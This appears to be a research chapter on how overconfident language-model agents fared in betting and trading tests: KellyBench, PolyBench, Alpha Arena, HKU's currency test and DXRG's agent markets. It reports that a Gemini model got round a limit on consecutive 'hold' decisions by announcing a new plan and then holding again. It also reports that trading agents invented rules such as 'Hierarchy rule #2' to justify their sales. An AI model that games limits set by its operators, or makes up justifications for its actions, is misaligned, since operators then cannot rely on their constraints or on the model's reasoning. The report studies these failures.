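Many professional gamblers protect themselves by staking only a fraction of what the formula recommends. With a quarter of the Kelly stake, the agent in this example would still have positive growth until k reached about 8. But if the agent has no edge, a smaller stake only slows its losses.

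### A simulated Premier League season

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find good bets and decide how much to stake on them over a whole season. Each agent started with £220 and bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League, one matchday at a time. It could bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or on whether a match would have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. The agents had decades of results, player statistics and past odds, and could write programs to analyse them. After each matchday, they received the latest results and could update their methods.

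The agents' instructions were to maximise the long-run growth of their money by following a rules-based strategy. They had to place at least one bet per matchday, but it could be as small as a penny. The bookmakers' odds included a margin of about 5.3%, so a bettor who knew no more than the bookmaker would lose about 5% of every pound staked.

Each of the five models played the season five times. In the table, a positive number in the last column means the model's forecasts were worse than the market's.

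| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs | Average bets | Log loss minus market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 115 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 202 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 221 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 360 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 178 | 0.080 |

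All five models lost money on average, and only three of the 25 runs made a profit. A simple baseline, the 1997 Dixon–Coles model of football scores, lost 15.4%. It did better than GLM, Gemini and Kimi but worse than GPT-5.4 and Claude, although according to one sentence in the paper it beat all five. An AI researcher with no sports betting experience and a week to build a strategy lost 4.3%. A person with two years' experience of football modelling made 5.1% from 39 bets, but the strategy had a 38% chance of losing money by that person's own probabilities.

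One season is too short to rank the best strategies. The 25 runs also used the same matches, so an unusual set of results would have affected many of them at once. When Grady and colleagues reshuffled Claude's daily returns 50,000 times, about a third of the simulated seasons ended in profit. GPT-5.4's better average is not statistically distinguishable from Claude's.

The models' training data probably contained the season's results, which should have made the test easier. In one run, GPT-5.4 noted that Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City, then followed its statistical model because the rules required it. Grady and colleagues saw no sign that agents used such knowledge to bet. Newer models have replaced all five, and GPT-6 Astra's calibration suggests the newer models might do better.

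### Poor forecasts, large stakes and broken plans

Grady and colleagues conclude that poor forecasts were the main reason for the losses. Their evidence is log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. In Kelly betting at odds with no margin, a bettor divides all their money among the possible outcomes in proportion to their forecasts, and their growth per bet equals the market's log loss minus their own. A log loss 0.016 higher than the market's, like that of GPT-5.4 and Claude, would mean losing about 1.6% per bet before the margin.

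That figure cannot separate overconfidence from ignorance. In the even-money example, an agent that estimates a 65% chance when the true chance is 55% has an excess log loss of 0.016, and so does an agent with no edge that estimates 59% when the truth is 50%. The first agent would make money if it knew its own record, whereas the second should stop betting.

When an agent chooses which bets to place, bad forecasts look like good opportunities. Suppose that each team has a 50% chance of winning every match, the odds reflect this, and draws are impossible. A model gives the home team a 60% chance in half the matches and a 40% chance in the rest, so its errors average zero. The agent backs the home team when the forecast is 60% and the away team when it is 40%. The forecasts therefore give every bet a 60% chance of winning, but the agent wins only half of them.

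On the first matchday of one of Claude's runs, its statistical model gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions. The bookmaker's odds implied 12.5%. If the model had been right, each £1 bet on Burnley would have made an average profit of £2.21. The full Kelly stake was about 32% of Claude's money. Claude used a quarter of that and staked £17, plus £11 on two other bets on the same match, and lost all £28.

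The agent then rebuilt its model to combine its own forecasts with the bookmakers' odds. Its money fell to £135 but recovered to £219 by the end of the season. Treating the odds as evidence directly counters overconfidence because it shrinks the edge the agent believes it has. Other agents rarely handled promoted teams this well, and 22 of the 25 runs had no general method for doing so. Also, 22 runs misjudged the chances of draws or unlikely winners.

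The instructions made some of these mistakes worse. In several runs, Claude recognised that the model was probably wrong about promoted teams but bet anyway because it was supposed to follow a model. A person with the same instructions might have done the same, so these losses were partly due to the test's rules.

The bookmaker's margin turned frequent betting into large losses. An agent with no edge that stakes 5% of its money on each bet loses about 0.25% of its money per bet on average. That adds up to about 25% over GPT-5.4's 115 bets and about 60% over Gemini's 360. So the margin alone could account for much of Gemini's 66% loss if its stakes were about 5%. A well-calibrated agent without an edge would have avoided nearly all of this loss by making penny bets. One GPT-5.4 run found that its log loss was 0.974, slightly worse than the market's 0.971, and bet a penny on 60% of matchdays.

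Stakes were clearly too large in some runs. In one of the runs where Gemini went bankrupt, it placed 13 bets on a single matchday, worth 38% of its money in total. In another, it always bet £10, however little it had left. Flat stakes like this can use up all of an agent's money, whereas staking a fixed share makes each bet smaller as the money runs down. In nine of the 25 runs, agents sized their bets without a principled method.

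In another seven runs, the agent wrote code for the Kelly rule and never used it. In the most extreme example, Kimi's Kelly function was correct, but after about 50 malformed commands in a row, the agent accidentally placed 98% of its money on the match between Burnley and Luton. Overconfidence did not cause that bet, so better calibration would not have prevented it. Agents also failed to use the betting tools correctly in 13 runs and declared the season over too early in eight.

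Some agents identified their problems but did not fix them. In one of GLM's runs, the agent noted that home teams it had given a 40% chance of winning had won only about 30% of the time. This is direct evidence of overconfidence, and the agent could have corrected it by lowering those forecasts. It wrote three documents criticising its own methods but did not change its forecasting model.

Agents that kept updating their models and strategies lost 11% on average, while those that never did lost 70%. This doesn't prove that updating helped, because the stronger models also updated more often. A separate experiment gives somewhat better evidence that the agents could have used the data more effectively. Grady and colleagues gave Claude the checklist that experts had used to grade the strategies, which included fractional Kelly staking and special treatment of promoted teams. Claude lost an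 average of 0.7% over three runs. Access to more than 30 research papers did not help.

The causes overlap too much to assign each a share of the losses. Separating them would require replaying the bets with corrected forecasts, then with smaller stakes, then without the execution errors. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) tested part of this on prediction markets by keeping the forecasts fixed and adding explicit rules for choosing bets, sizing them and limiting risk. The rules substantially improved results, but the sample was modest and the paper describes its findings as preliminary.

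### Whether confident bets paid more

In *PolyBench*, Cheng, Liu and Long (2026) examined a simpler way to use confidence. They recorded Polymarket prices, order books and related news between 6 and 12 February 2026, and showed them to seven models. The models could decline to bet, and the simulation ignored any bet with a stated confidence of 60% or less. They compared equal stakes with stakes proportional to confidence, where a bet with 90% confidence received $9 and one with 70% received $7. The simulation filled each order from the recorded offers, so the results include the spread and price impact.

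| Model | Correct bets | Average confidence | Return with equal stakes | Return with weighted stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | 85.9% | +11.1% | +17.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.0% | 85.5% | +4.1% | +6.2% |
| Trinity-Large | 42.7% | 87.1% | −12.4% | −9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5% | 83.8% | −15.3% | −11.4% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 59.1% | 86.2% | −15.9% | −12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | 83.6% | −19.4% | −17.8% |
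| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.6% | 80.8% | −26.1% | −25.2% |

Weighting improved returns for all seven models, by 0.9 to 6.5 percentage points, but it did not turn any loss into a profit. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the models gave higher confidence to better bets. Confidence can be higher for better bets even when it is far too high overall, as it was here. The effect on returns was bound to be small because stakes could only vary between $6 and $10.

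The stakes also did not depend on the price. A model with 90% confidence in a contract would bet $9 whether the contract cost 60 cents or 88 cents. Under the Kelly rule, it would stake 75% of its money in the first case and about 17% in the second. PolyBench therefore does not test whether the models could use their confidence to size bets properly, though it does show that their confidence was somewhat informative.

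Overconfidence alone does not explain which models lost the most. The two profitable models had the smallest gaps between confidence and accuracy, but Trinity had the largest gap, at 44 points, and still lost less than DeepSeek, Grok, GPT-OSS or MiniMax. Profit also depends on the price a model pays for its contracts. A model that is right 75% of the time loses money if it pays 80 cents for each, and one that is right less than half the time can profit if its contracts are cheap enough.

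The profits may be luck. A few bets on unlikely events returned more than 1,000%, and MiMo's average return per trade was only 0.02 standard deviations above zero. Even with 5,000 independent trades, that average would be about 1.4 standard errors above zero, which happens quite often by chance. Gemini's profit is even weaker evidence of skill. The losses of Grok, GPT-OSS and MiniMax were much more consistent and are hard to attribute to bad luck.

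The models' confidence also changed little with the subject. Cheng and colleagues compared MiMo, Gemini and Trinity across eight topics and found average confidence between 80 and 90% on every topic. The three models did well on politics and lost heavily on cryptocurrency. An agent that had learned from its record would have been less confident about cryptocurrency or avoided those markets.

Even a real edge would have been hard to exploit with large stakes. When Cheng and colleagues raised the base stake from $10 towards $1,000, price impact reduced the returns. Gemini's profit shrank quickly, while MiMo's held up until the stake reached about $500 and then fell.

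## The Alpha Arena trading contests

PolyBench only simulated its bets. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, by the US AI lab Nof1, describes the first season of Alpha Arena, a trading contest with real money. Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each and let them trade cryptocurrency without human intervention for 17 days, ending on 3 November 2025.

### How the models traded

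Four of the models were American (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4) and two were Chinese (Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1). All six used the Hyperliquid exchange to trade perpetual futures on six coins. These contracts follow a coin's price and never expire. A trader can go long to profit if the price rises, or short to profit if it falls. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), the rules allowed leverage of up to 20 times.

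Every two to three minutes, each model received recent prices, trading volumes, technical indicators and the state of its own account. It got no news and no record of its earlier decisions. All six had the same instructions to make as much profit as possible. To open a position, a model had to state the position's size and leverage, the prices at which it would take a profit or cut a loss, and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

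Nof1 published one of Claude's trades in full. On 19 October, with $10,259 in its account, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at 20x leverage and a confidence of 0.72. It put up about a third of its money for a position worth about $67,000, or 6.5 times its account. The order filled at $108,026, $43.50 above the price Claude had seen. Over the next 16 hours, Claude reviewed the position 443 times and held it each time. The price then reached Claude's target of $111,000, and the position sold automatically for a profit of about $1,840 before fees, but Claude still finished the season with a large loss.

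### Fees and leverage

In early runs before the contest, trading costs dominated the results. The agents traded too often and took quick profits smaller than the fees.

Hyperliquid's *Fees* lists a charge of 0.045% for an order that trades immediately, so opening and closing a position (a round trip) costs 0.09% of its value. The exchange charges this on the whole position, including the borrowed part. If the position is ten times the size of the account, each round trip costs 0.9% of the trader's own money. The table shows how much fees alone shrink an account whose trades otherwise break even.

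| Position relative to account | Cost of one round trip | Account lost after 100 round trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 0.09% | 9% |
| 5 times | 0.45% | 36% |
| 10 times | 0.9% | 59% |
| 20 times | 1.8% | 84% |

The fee falls to 0.04% for accounts that trade more than $5 million in 14 days, which would reduce the 59% for 100 round trips to about 55%. Orders that wait in the book are charged only 0.015%, but they may never fill.

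Leverage multiplies a trade's gain and its fee equally, so it does not change how far the price has to move for the trade to break even. A trade that captures a price move of 0.05% loses money at any leverage. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) describes an example among the agents of the researchers' own company, which mostly made simulated trades at live prices. The busiest agent made 1,507 trades and lost an average of 0.043% on each after a 0.09% fee. Before the fee, it gained about 0.047% per trade, which is too small to distinguish from luck. If the gain was real, the agent's edge was about half the fee. An agent with a belief ratio of 2 would make such trades, but so would a calibrated agent told to trade often, and the company had set this one up as a high-tempo trader.

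Nof1 responded to the overtrading by changing the prompt to require an exit plan for every position and encourage fewer, larger trades. The new prompt also introduced leverage and told the models to size positions according to their confidence. Fewer trades with more distant targets should reduce the share of profits lost to fees. But an overconfident model that follows the sizing instruction will take larger positions, so the large positions in the contest were partly Nof1's choice.

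Small details of the prompt also affected the models' behavior. Several models read a list of prices in the wrong order, even though the prompt explained the order, until Nof1 reversed the list. In another early version, tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Nof1 allowed no more than three "hold" decisions in a row. The model got around the limit by announcing a new trading plan and then holding again.

### Final balances

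News reports agree on the final balances of the two winners but not those of the other four models. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* gives each model's profit or loss, and Sina's percentages match. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025) attributes different figures to Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, and says the contest's website showed worse figures. The table also includes a snapshot from Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, taken on 31 October, three days before the contest ended.

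| Model | Final balance (Protos) | Final balance (ForkLog) | Balance on 31 October | Fees by 31 October | Average confidence by 31 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 | $13,121 | $1,565 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 | $14,764 | $568 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 | $8,835 | $482 | 0.66 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 | $6,119 | $329 | 0.66 |
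| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 | $3,307 | $1,284 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 | $2,473 | $498 | 0.63 |

The disagreement makes little difference to the overall result. The six models together lost 28% of their money according to one source and 30% according to the other.

The number of trades is a poor guide to what a model paid in fees. Protos reports that Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 by the end of the season, while Claude made 38 trades. Qwen made 43, by Sina's count, yet paid the most, at $1,654. Qwen therefore paid about $38 per trade and Gemini less than $6. If all of their orders traded immediately, the average position would have been worth about $43,000 for Qwen and $6,000 for Gemini.

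Fees were also not the main reason for the losses. By Protos' figures, they made up 23% of Gemini's $5,671 loss, whereas trading costs caused most of the shortfall for Barber and Odean's most active households. The remaining $4,340 came mostly from prices moving against Gemini's positions. Every long position in these contracts has a matching short one, so other traders gained most of that money. They may have been better informed than Gemini, or luckier.

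Luck could easily explain the winners. Around 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) simulated random trading in the same coins with similar leverage and frequency, and about 10% of the random runs did as well as the best model had at that point. If six traders each have an independent 10% chance of such a gain, the chance that at least one gets it is 47%. By the end, none of the models had done better than random trading. The ranking was also unstable. DeepSeek led on 31 October but lost 29% of its balance in the last three days, while GPT-5's balance rose by at least half.

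### Confidence and results

Before the season ended, Nof1 reported that Qwen consistently gave the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, and that confidence seemed unrelated to performance. In the final results, the ranking by profit matched the ranking by confidence, with Qwen at the top of both, GPT-5 at the bottom and three models tied on confidence in between. A match like this would happen by chance about once in 120 times. However, it is weak evidence that confidence predicts profit, because the models' order by confidence had been the same in earlier runs while their order by profit had varied.

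The models' confidence scores may be much too high. Protos gives win rates of 25 to 30% for all six models, while their average confidence was between 63 and 83%. If the scores were meant as probabilities of making a profit, every model was overconfident by at least 33 percentage points. But Nof1 had not published the system prompt when it described the contest, so it is unclear whether a score of 0.72 meant a 72% chance of profit or just strong conviction.

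The win rates are less bad than they look. In Claude's bitcoin trade, the target was $2,974 above the purchase price and the stop-loss was $1,665 below it. A price that moves at random would reach the target first only about 36% of the time. Over many trades like this, an agent with no edge would lose on nearly two thirds of them and still break even before costs. Claude's stated confidence was twice that 36%, which would imply a very large edge if it was a probability.

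Alpha Arena's records could help settle this. The models stated their confidence before each outcome, and Sina notes that anyone can check the first season's trades on Hyperliquid's blockchain. A researcher could therefore replay the trades with corrected confidence scores. The corrections would be rough, though, because Claude made only 38 trades and Qwen only 43.

### Contests on US stocks

Nof1 held a second round, Season 1.5, for two weeks from 20 November 2025. Eight models traded contracts that track the Nasdaq-100 index and US technology stocks such as Tesla and Nvidia. Each model received $10,000 in each of four formats, for a total of $320,000 across all eight. According to Sina, one format was standard, one required strict limits on losses, one showed the models their rivals' balances and rankings, and one lifted the limits on leverage.

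Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of the money, according to a 2026 Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor. If the models had traded at random, without trading costs or leverage, about half of the results would be expected to be profitable. However, the results are not independent, because the same eight models traded the same few stocks over the same two weeks. High leverage also makes losses typical even without bad forecasts, as with the bettor who staked too much on favourable bets.

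Grok 4.20 did best, gaining about 35% in the format that showed rivals' results and 12% across all four formats, so it averaged less than 5% in the other three. In its best format it made 158 trades, while Qwen, with the same prompt, made 1,418, or about 100 a day. In the first season, Qwen averaged fewer than three a day. Overtrading therefore doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of a model, and may depend more on the market and the instructions.

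The fees on those 1,418 trades are harder to calculate because the stock contracts traded on trade.xyz, which runs on Hyperliquid but can set its own fees. Hyperliquid's current rules allow total charges as low as 0.0045% per order for some markets of this kind, and 0.09% or more for others. If each of Qwen's trades opened and closed a position worth as much as its account, fees would have taken about 12% of its money at 0.0045% per order and 92% at 0.09%.

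Azhang told Bloomberg that the models mistime trades, choose the wrong position sizes and trade too often. He also believes they weigh signals such as analyst ratings and insider transactions poorly. These faults would reflect a lack of edge rather than overconfidence, although a model that estimated its edge accurately would trade less.

Other public contests have had similar results. The same article cites the blog Flat Circle, which tracked 11 of them. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. A profitable model in every contest is weak evidence of skill, because even a group of random traders will usually include one who makes money. Jim Moran, who writes the blog, considers most of these experiments too short and noisy for firm conclusions. The contests could also miss successful agents, since anyone who builds a profitable one has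 good reason to keep it secret.

The models in both Alpha Arena rounds are about a year old. Nof1 plans a second season with web search and longer reasoning, but Sina reported that it had not started as of late November 2026.

### Currency trading in Hong Kong

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a newer test by the University of Hong Kong. From April 2026, ten models traded for six weeks with $100,000 each. They could trade major currencies such as the euro and the yen, precious metals, and the S&P index of US stocks. All had the same tools, leverage settings and live market data, and none was given a strategy. The university calls this live trading but does not say whether the money was real.

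Returns ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen3.5 Plus to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek V3.2. Kimi K2.5 and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite also made money, GPT-5.4 and GLM roughly broke even, and MiniMax and Claude Opus 4.6 had substantial losses. These results are much less extreme than those in Alpha Arena, although the test lasted more than twice as long as either round. Smaller positions and calmer markets could both explain the difference.

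DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000 trades, and DeepSeek and Claude were among the biggest losers. The three most profitable models each made between 500 and 800. This is consistent with overtrading, but HKU Business School does not break the losses down into trading costs and bad positions. DeepSeek and Gemini also used relatively high leverage, which could have produced large losses with far fewer trades. GPT-5.4 kept its positions small, which limited both its gains and its losses. Without the models' stated probabilities, we cannot tell whether GPT-5.4 was better calibrated than the others or just more cautious.

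### Too small to move prices

None of these tests can show what happens when overconfident agents make up a large part of a market. When Claude bought its 0.62 bitcoin, its position was about 0.002% of the roughly $2.7 billion in open bitcoin contracts on Hyperliquid. Even if all six models had made the same trade at once, the effect on the price would probably have been negligible.

The models often disagreed. Nof1 found that Claude almost never went short, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini did so much more often, although all had the same data and instructions. This is mildly reassuring about correlated errors between different companies' models, but we can infer little from it about many copies of one model, which would be more likely to take the same side.

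Followers could also have added to the contestants' trades by copying them. The accounts were public, so other people could copy a model's trades automatically, and Datawallet published instructions for doing so. Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the exchange Binance, pointed out that if many people follow the same model, its trades could start to move prices. A hundred people who copied Claude's bitcoin trade with accounts of the same size would have tried to buy about $6.7 million of bitcoin at nearly the same moment. They would have paid more than Claude did, and later all tried to sell at the same target price.

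## Thousands of user-funded agents on DX Terminal Pro and its successor

Agents made up the whole market on DX Terminal Pro, which ran from 26 February to 18 March 2026, whereas those in Alpha Arena traded too little to move the price of bitcoin. Owners put real ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into 3,505 accounts called vaults, and a language-model agent traded the money in each one. DXRG (2026), which ran the event, announced beforehand that people could not place trades themselves. In June, DXRG started a second fleet, whose agents traded leveraged contracts, mostly with simulated money.

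DXRG's own staff wrote the main papers on both systems. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe the first in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, and their later paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), covers both. The papers conclude that the software around a model affects its trading more than the model does. DXRG builds such software, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Anyone can check the first system's trades on the blockchain, but DXRG has published only summary data for the second. In the company's favour, the later paper reports heavy losses and retracts three of its earlier findings.

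### How the first market worked

The agents traded 12 memecoins, which are tokens that make no payments and are worth only what the next buyer will pay, so having an edge meant predicting what the other agents would do. Each token traded against a pool of that token and ETH rather than through an order book. A purchase added ETH to the pool and raised the price, and a sale did the reverse. Every purchase or sale cost 2.3% in fees. From time to time, DXRG eliminated the token with the lowest market value, used its pool to buy the leading token and compensated the holders.

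All the agents used the same model, Qwen3-235B, and the same prompt template. About every five minutes, each one received prices, trading volumes, its portfolio and its recent decisions, then chose to buy, sell or do nothing. Owners could write instructions and set sliders for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding time and diversification. Agents traded on 2.8% of their turns at the lowest activity setting and 16.8% at the highest. The trade-size slider moved the typical purchase from about 2% of a vault's available ETH to about 95%.

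### Where the money went

The median vault ended with 49.2% of what it started with, and only 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Fees alone could cause a loss that large. An agent that puts its whole vault into a token and sells it again at the same price keeps 95.5% of its money. After 15 such round trips, it has about half left. An agent on the highest activity setting made two or more trades an hour, so it could make 15 round trips in about 15 hours.

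This only illustrates what the fee can do and does not account for the actual losses. The agents traded about $20 million in total, so they paid roughly $460,000 in fees. In its launch release, DXRG (2026) reported $6.1 million in deposits, and more arrived later. Fees therefore took at most about 7.5% of all deposits. They could still explain a typical loss of half if the smaller vaults traded much more heavily than the larger ones, but falling token prices more likely caused most of the typical loss.

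Much of that money probably went to other vaults. Owners deposited 4,984 ETH over the event and withdrew 4,589, or 92%. Only the agents could trade, so when one bought at a high price, the ETH it paid was available to whichever agents sold next. The 92% and the median of 0.492 are compatible if small vaults did worse than large ones, a few vaults gained a lot, or the median counts only money that agents put into tokens. Barton and colleagues do not say which of these explanations applies.

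People also tend to lose money on memecoins. According to Fortune (2026), about 66% of the 1.48 million wallets that bought Donald Trump's memecoin had lost money by the end of June 2026. The agents' results look worse, since about 84% of them made no profit, but the comparison is rough because the Trump figure covers one token over 17 months, while the agents traded 12 tokens over three weeks.

Some owners may also have had a reason to trade other than expected profits. MEXC's *DX Terminal Pro Review* (2026) describes a later distribution of tokens to participants, weighted 80% by how much their vaults had traded. If owners expected this reward, a high activity setting made sense even if each trade lost a little. It is unclear whether they knew about it in time.

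### Buying and selling together

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. At the peak, agents made 441 purchases in a minute. They did not communicate with each other, but they all read the same market data, and each purchase raised the price and volume that the next agents saw.

Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 sell cascades, which they define as at least ten vaults selling the same token within ten minutes. Ordinary trading could meet that definition once eliminations had reduced the market to five tokens. If half of the roughly 300,000 recorded actions were sales, the agents made about 50 sales in an average ten minutes, or ten per token. The largest cascade clearly went beyond ordinary trading, with 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN, typically 9.5 seconds apart. That is faster than the average rate of sales across the whole market.

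Two other statistics have similar problems. The average overlap between two vaults' portfolios rose from 0.304 to 0.473 on a scale from 0 (no tokens in common) to 1 (the same tokens), but some of that rise was inevitable because the number of tokens fell. Also, 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the token. Barton and colleagues take this as evidence that different settings and instructions made copies of one model behave differently. They probably did, but the 92.9% would also include trades from a period with 400 purchases and a single sale.

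It is hard to tell how much of the herding came from overconfidence, because nobody recorded what the agents expected. Buying a rising token is reasonable for an agent that correctly expects others to follow, and the first buyers of FEET may have done well. The agents that bought near the peak were more likely to have overestimated their edge. Barton and colleagues suggest that the shared model, prompt and data all amplified the herding, but they do not separate these causes. The price swings hurt only participants, because nobody else could hold the tokens during the event.

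### Agents that refused to trade

Before the launch, DXRG had the opposite problem, because its test agents often saw a price move, noted the 2.3% fee and did nothing. When another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the agents' reasoning, fees were the main reason for 32.5% of their decisions not to trade.

DXRG revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks and tested versions on 3,000 saved market situations. Agents mentioned fees in 3% of their reasoning when the sentence about the fee was in the eighth paragraph, and in 74% when the next version moved it to the first. DXRG eventually placed the fee next to a statement that tokens typically move 10 to 50% a day. The share of refusals due mainly to fees then fell below 10%.

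The change to the prompt probably did not improve the agents' judgment. A large price move gives an agent no edge unless it can predict the direction. If a token will rise or fall by 20%, an agent has to predict the direction correctly about 62% of the time to recover the fees on buying and selling it. An agent that can't predict that well should keep its ETH. In the live event, an agent that never traded would have done at least as well as about 84% of the vaults. Some of the refusals that DXRG treated as a fault were probably good decisions, and the change may have caused some of the later losses.

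Other changes corrected misunderstandings. In one test, agents placed 4,938 orders in three hours to sell a token called DOGPANTS because its price was crashing before its elimination. Holding it would have entitled them to compensation. Describing the compensation before the crash fixed most of this. Agents also invented rules, such as "Hierarchy rule #2", to justify 57% of their sales. DXRG reduced that to 3% in tests by telling agents that past decisions were not precedents and forbidding invented rules. Invented justifications still appeared in 13.3% of trades early in the live event and 6.1% by the end.

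Agents also treated some numbers in the prompt as targets. DXRG once gave each activity level a minimum share of turns on which to do nothing, intending it as a rough guide. The agents tried to match these figures, and those on the highest activity setting ended up trading less often than those on the middle one. When the prompt said "allocate up to 33%", some agents kept adjusting their holdings to exactly a third each.

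In these experiments, the same model could look reckless or timid depending on where a sentence appeared in its prompt. This matters for measuring overconfidence, because a belief ratio estimated from how often the model trades would apply only to that prompt.

### The second fleet

The successor, DXAP, let users create agents that traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, the exchange that hosted Alpha Arena. Between 8 June and 15 August 2026, users created more than 500 agents, of which 91 to 117 were active at any one time. Most ran on a newer Qwen model, Qwen3.7-plus, and traded a simulated $10,000 at live prices. A few accounts used real money, with positions between $14 and $2,000.

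Barton and colleagues compared the agents with 1,961 human traders sampled from Hyperliquid's leaderboard, each with between $1,000 and $100,000 in their account. The table covers the four days up to 15 August, except for the share of profitable accounts, which covers a week.

| | Agents | Human retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Round trips that made a profit | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per round trip | −0.094% | +0.002% |
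| Profitable accounts | 15% | 53% |
| Median holding time | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| Positions that bet on a rise | about 78% | about 60% |
| Median position as a share of the account | 9.6% | 2.2% |

The agents did worse on every measure of profit, but four days is a short time. Positions opened on the same day tend to win or lose together, and Barton and colleagues estimate that ignoring this makes the margins of error in their data about 2.5 times too small. With that correction, the nine-point gap in winning trades is only about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be luck. The agents also bet on rising prices more often, so a bad few days for the market would have hurt them more. A leaderboard may also over-represent traders who are doing well.

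The losses are clearer over a longer period. Between 8 June and 26 July, the fleet lost $217,000 after fees of 0.055% per order. Without fees, it would have lost $148,000, so fees account for just under a third of the loss.

However, the simulation filled every order at the current price, with no spread or price impact, and charged no funding, a regular payment between the two sides of a perpetual contract. If the spread and price impact had cost as much as the fees, total costs would have been $138,000, nearly as much as the loss from price movements. The simulation also can't show whether the rest of the money lost would have gone to better-informed traders, because nobody was on the other side of the simulated trades.

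### The same leverage in every market

The agents hardly adjusted their leverage to a contract's risk. Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by the contract's volatility over the 24 hours before each purchase or sale. Median leverage was 5 in every group.

| Group | Typical hourly price move | Median position | Liquidations | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
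| Calmest | 0.31% | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.106% |
| Second | 0.49% | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.343% |
| Third | 0.70% | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.445% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.490% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.549% |
| Most volatile | 1.75% | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.982% |

With leverage of 5, a price move of about 20% against the trader uses up the collateral. That is about 13 times a typical day's move in the least volatile group of contracts, but only 2.3 times in the most volatile group. To keep the same margin of safety in the most volatile group, an agent would have needed leverage of about 0.9, which means not borrowing. The Kelly rule would require an even larger cut, because for a given edge, it makes position size inversely proportional to the square of volatility. The agents instead took somewhat larger positions in the more volatile contracts.

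As volatility rose, the liquidation rate increased mostly between the first and third groups and was roughly level after that. The simulation also waited about twice as long as Hyperliquid would before liquidating a position, so real accounts with the same positions would have had more liquidations.

Only 3.2% of positions ended in liquidation, but these accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing positions. A $5,000 position with 5x leverage has $1,000 of collateral, so 205 liquidations of that size would cost about $205,000, nearly as much as the fleet's whole net loss.

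Owners mostly determined the leverage. It rose by an average of 0.425 for each step on the risk slider, and when owners named a figure in their instructions, the agents mostly followed it. Liquidations were concentrated among agents that followed price trends and had the highest frequency setting. These agents made about 11% of the trades but had 128 of the 205 liquidations. About 18% of their positions were liquidated, compared with about 1.4% of all other positions. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions.

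Owners chose these settings, so other differences between owners could explain part of the gap. But independent tests also find that limits on position size affect risk. In *TrustTrade* (2026), agents that could invest all their money at once earned about 30%, but their portfolios fell about 12% from their peak along the way. Agents that could invest only part of their money earned less and had smaller falls, as did human traders.

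### Chasing what had already risen

The agents in the second fleet tended to enter markets that had just risen. Markets that had gone up more than 0.75% in the past hour were about 2.5 times as common among the agents' entries as they were overall. In the four hours before a typical entry, the price had moved 1.37% in the direction of the agent's bet. In the four hours after, it moved 0.07% the other way, which is not clearly different from zero.

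The agents' choices among fast-rising contracts did 0.08% worse than random picks over the next hour. Barton and colleagues found a similar pattern in 4,096 purchases on DX Terminal Pro, where tokens that had risen more before the purchase did worse afterwards. Chasing trends therefore gave the agents no advantage in either market and may have slightly reduced their returns.

Part of this behaviour came from the agents' prompt, which listed nine contracts: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded. The agents opened 46.5% of their new positions in these contracts, compared with 8.9% if they had chosen at random. That alone doesn't prove the list mattered, because the agents might have looked for big movers anyway.

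Comparing the gainers on either side of the list's cutoff gives more convincing evidence. The third-biggest gainer was on the list and the fourth was not, although market conditions were similar for both. Agents entered the third 290 times and the fourth 160 times. After adjusting for the general decline in selection with rank, Barton and colleagues estimate that being on the list raised a contract's chance of selection by 75%. So a designer's choice to show only three gainers affected which contracts the agents bought.

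### Warnings and automatic orders

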